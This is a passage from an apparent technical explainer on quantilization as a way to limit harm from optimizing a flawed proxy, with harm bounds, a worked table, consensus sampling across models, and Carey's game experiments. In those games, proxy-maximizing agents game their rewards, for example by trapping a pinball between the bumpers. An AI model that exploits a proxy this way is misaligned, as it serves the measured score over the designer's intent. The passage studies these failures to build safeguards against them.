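A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution D, or 100 times for q = 0.01. Suppose one action in 10,000 under D does harm of 1,000 and the rest do none. D's expected harm is then 0.1, and the quantilizer's is at most 10. A maximizer that ranks the harmful action highest does harm of 1,000 every time.

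Suppose the proxy values under D are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the trusted distribution's expected harm is 0.01. The guarantee then depends on q as follows:

| Share q | Expected proxy value | Largest expected harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

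A quantilizer can't raise the probability of any action by more than a factor of 1/q, but a KL penalty doesn't guarantee such a limit. The heavy-tailed policy with a divergence of 0.15 raised the probability of extreme errors from one in a billion to 1 percent, a factor of ten million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a larger divergence, 4.6, but can raise the probability of any action by at most a factor of 100.

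The trusted distribution takes the place of the uncertainty set, and the planner gives up actions that are rare or absent in that distribution, however good they are. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on hidden effects being harmful. Suppose 99 percent of the actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the rest have a hidden harm of 99. The average hidden effect under the trusted distribution is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may choose only the harmful actions. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, imitating the trusted distribution is the only strategy with a guarantee.

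Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. An agent that draws ten actions from the top 1 percent can make a harmful sequence up to 100¹⁰ times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes under an assumption about how costs arise, and shows how to compute the policy in a reasonable time.

According to a comment in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, training a quantilizer is an open problem. A developer can avoid training by drawing 1,000 responses from a trusted model and picking one at random from the ten with the highest proxy reward. This limits expected harm to 100 times that of the trusted model, and choosing the best of n responses limits it to n times. But the number of draws grows as the selected fraction q shrinks, and the developer still needs a trusted model whose expected harm is small.

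*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) relaxes this last requirement. Its method uses k models, at least s of which should be safe, and doesn't require the user to know which. It draws a response from a random model and tends to reject the response unless enough of the other models also give it a reasonable probability. If two of three models give a harmful response a probability of 0.0001, the third can't make it common, even with a probability of 0.9. The resulting risk is comparable to that of the safest s models. The method returns no answer after too many rejections, which happens often if the safe models rarely agree. It also wouldn't filter out a flaw common to all the models.

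### Help beyond the guarantee

A method may still help when its assumptions fail. The truck with a budgeted safety margin rarely exceeded its limit even when the weights lay outside the protected set. The simulated robots that trained against disturbing forces performed better with unfamiliar masses and friction.

Carey tested quantilizers directly in three games with misleading proxies. One game rewarded a car for moving right instead of reaching the finish, and another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third rewarded a pinball player for the score, even if the player raised it by trapping the ball between the bumpers, which the designer didn't want. In all three, the agent that maximized the proxy exploited it and did poorly on the true objective. The quantilizers did better, although the theory covered only the pinball game.

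Imitating the human demonstrations was harder to beat. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation in the hopping robot game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball. The networks only approximated true quantilizers, and each result comes from five training runs.

Protection helps against an unmodelled error only if it moves the decision in a useful direction. With the forgotten disposal cost of 3 per unsold unit, the seller who minimizes regret orders 84 units and earns 290.7, more than the 280 from ordering 100. If the model had instead left out a loss of 3 for each customer turned away, ordering 84 would earn 362.7, less than the 400 from ordering 100.
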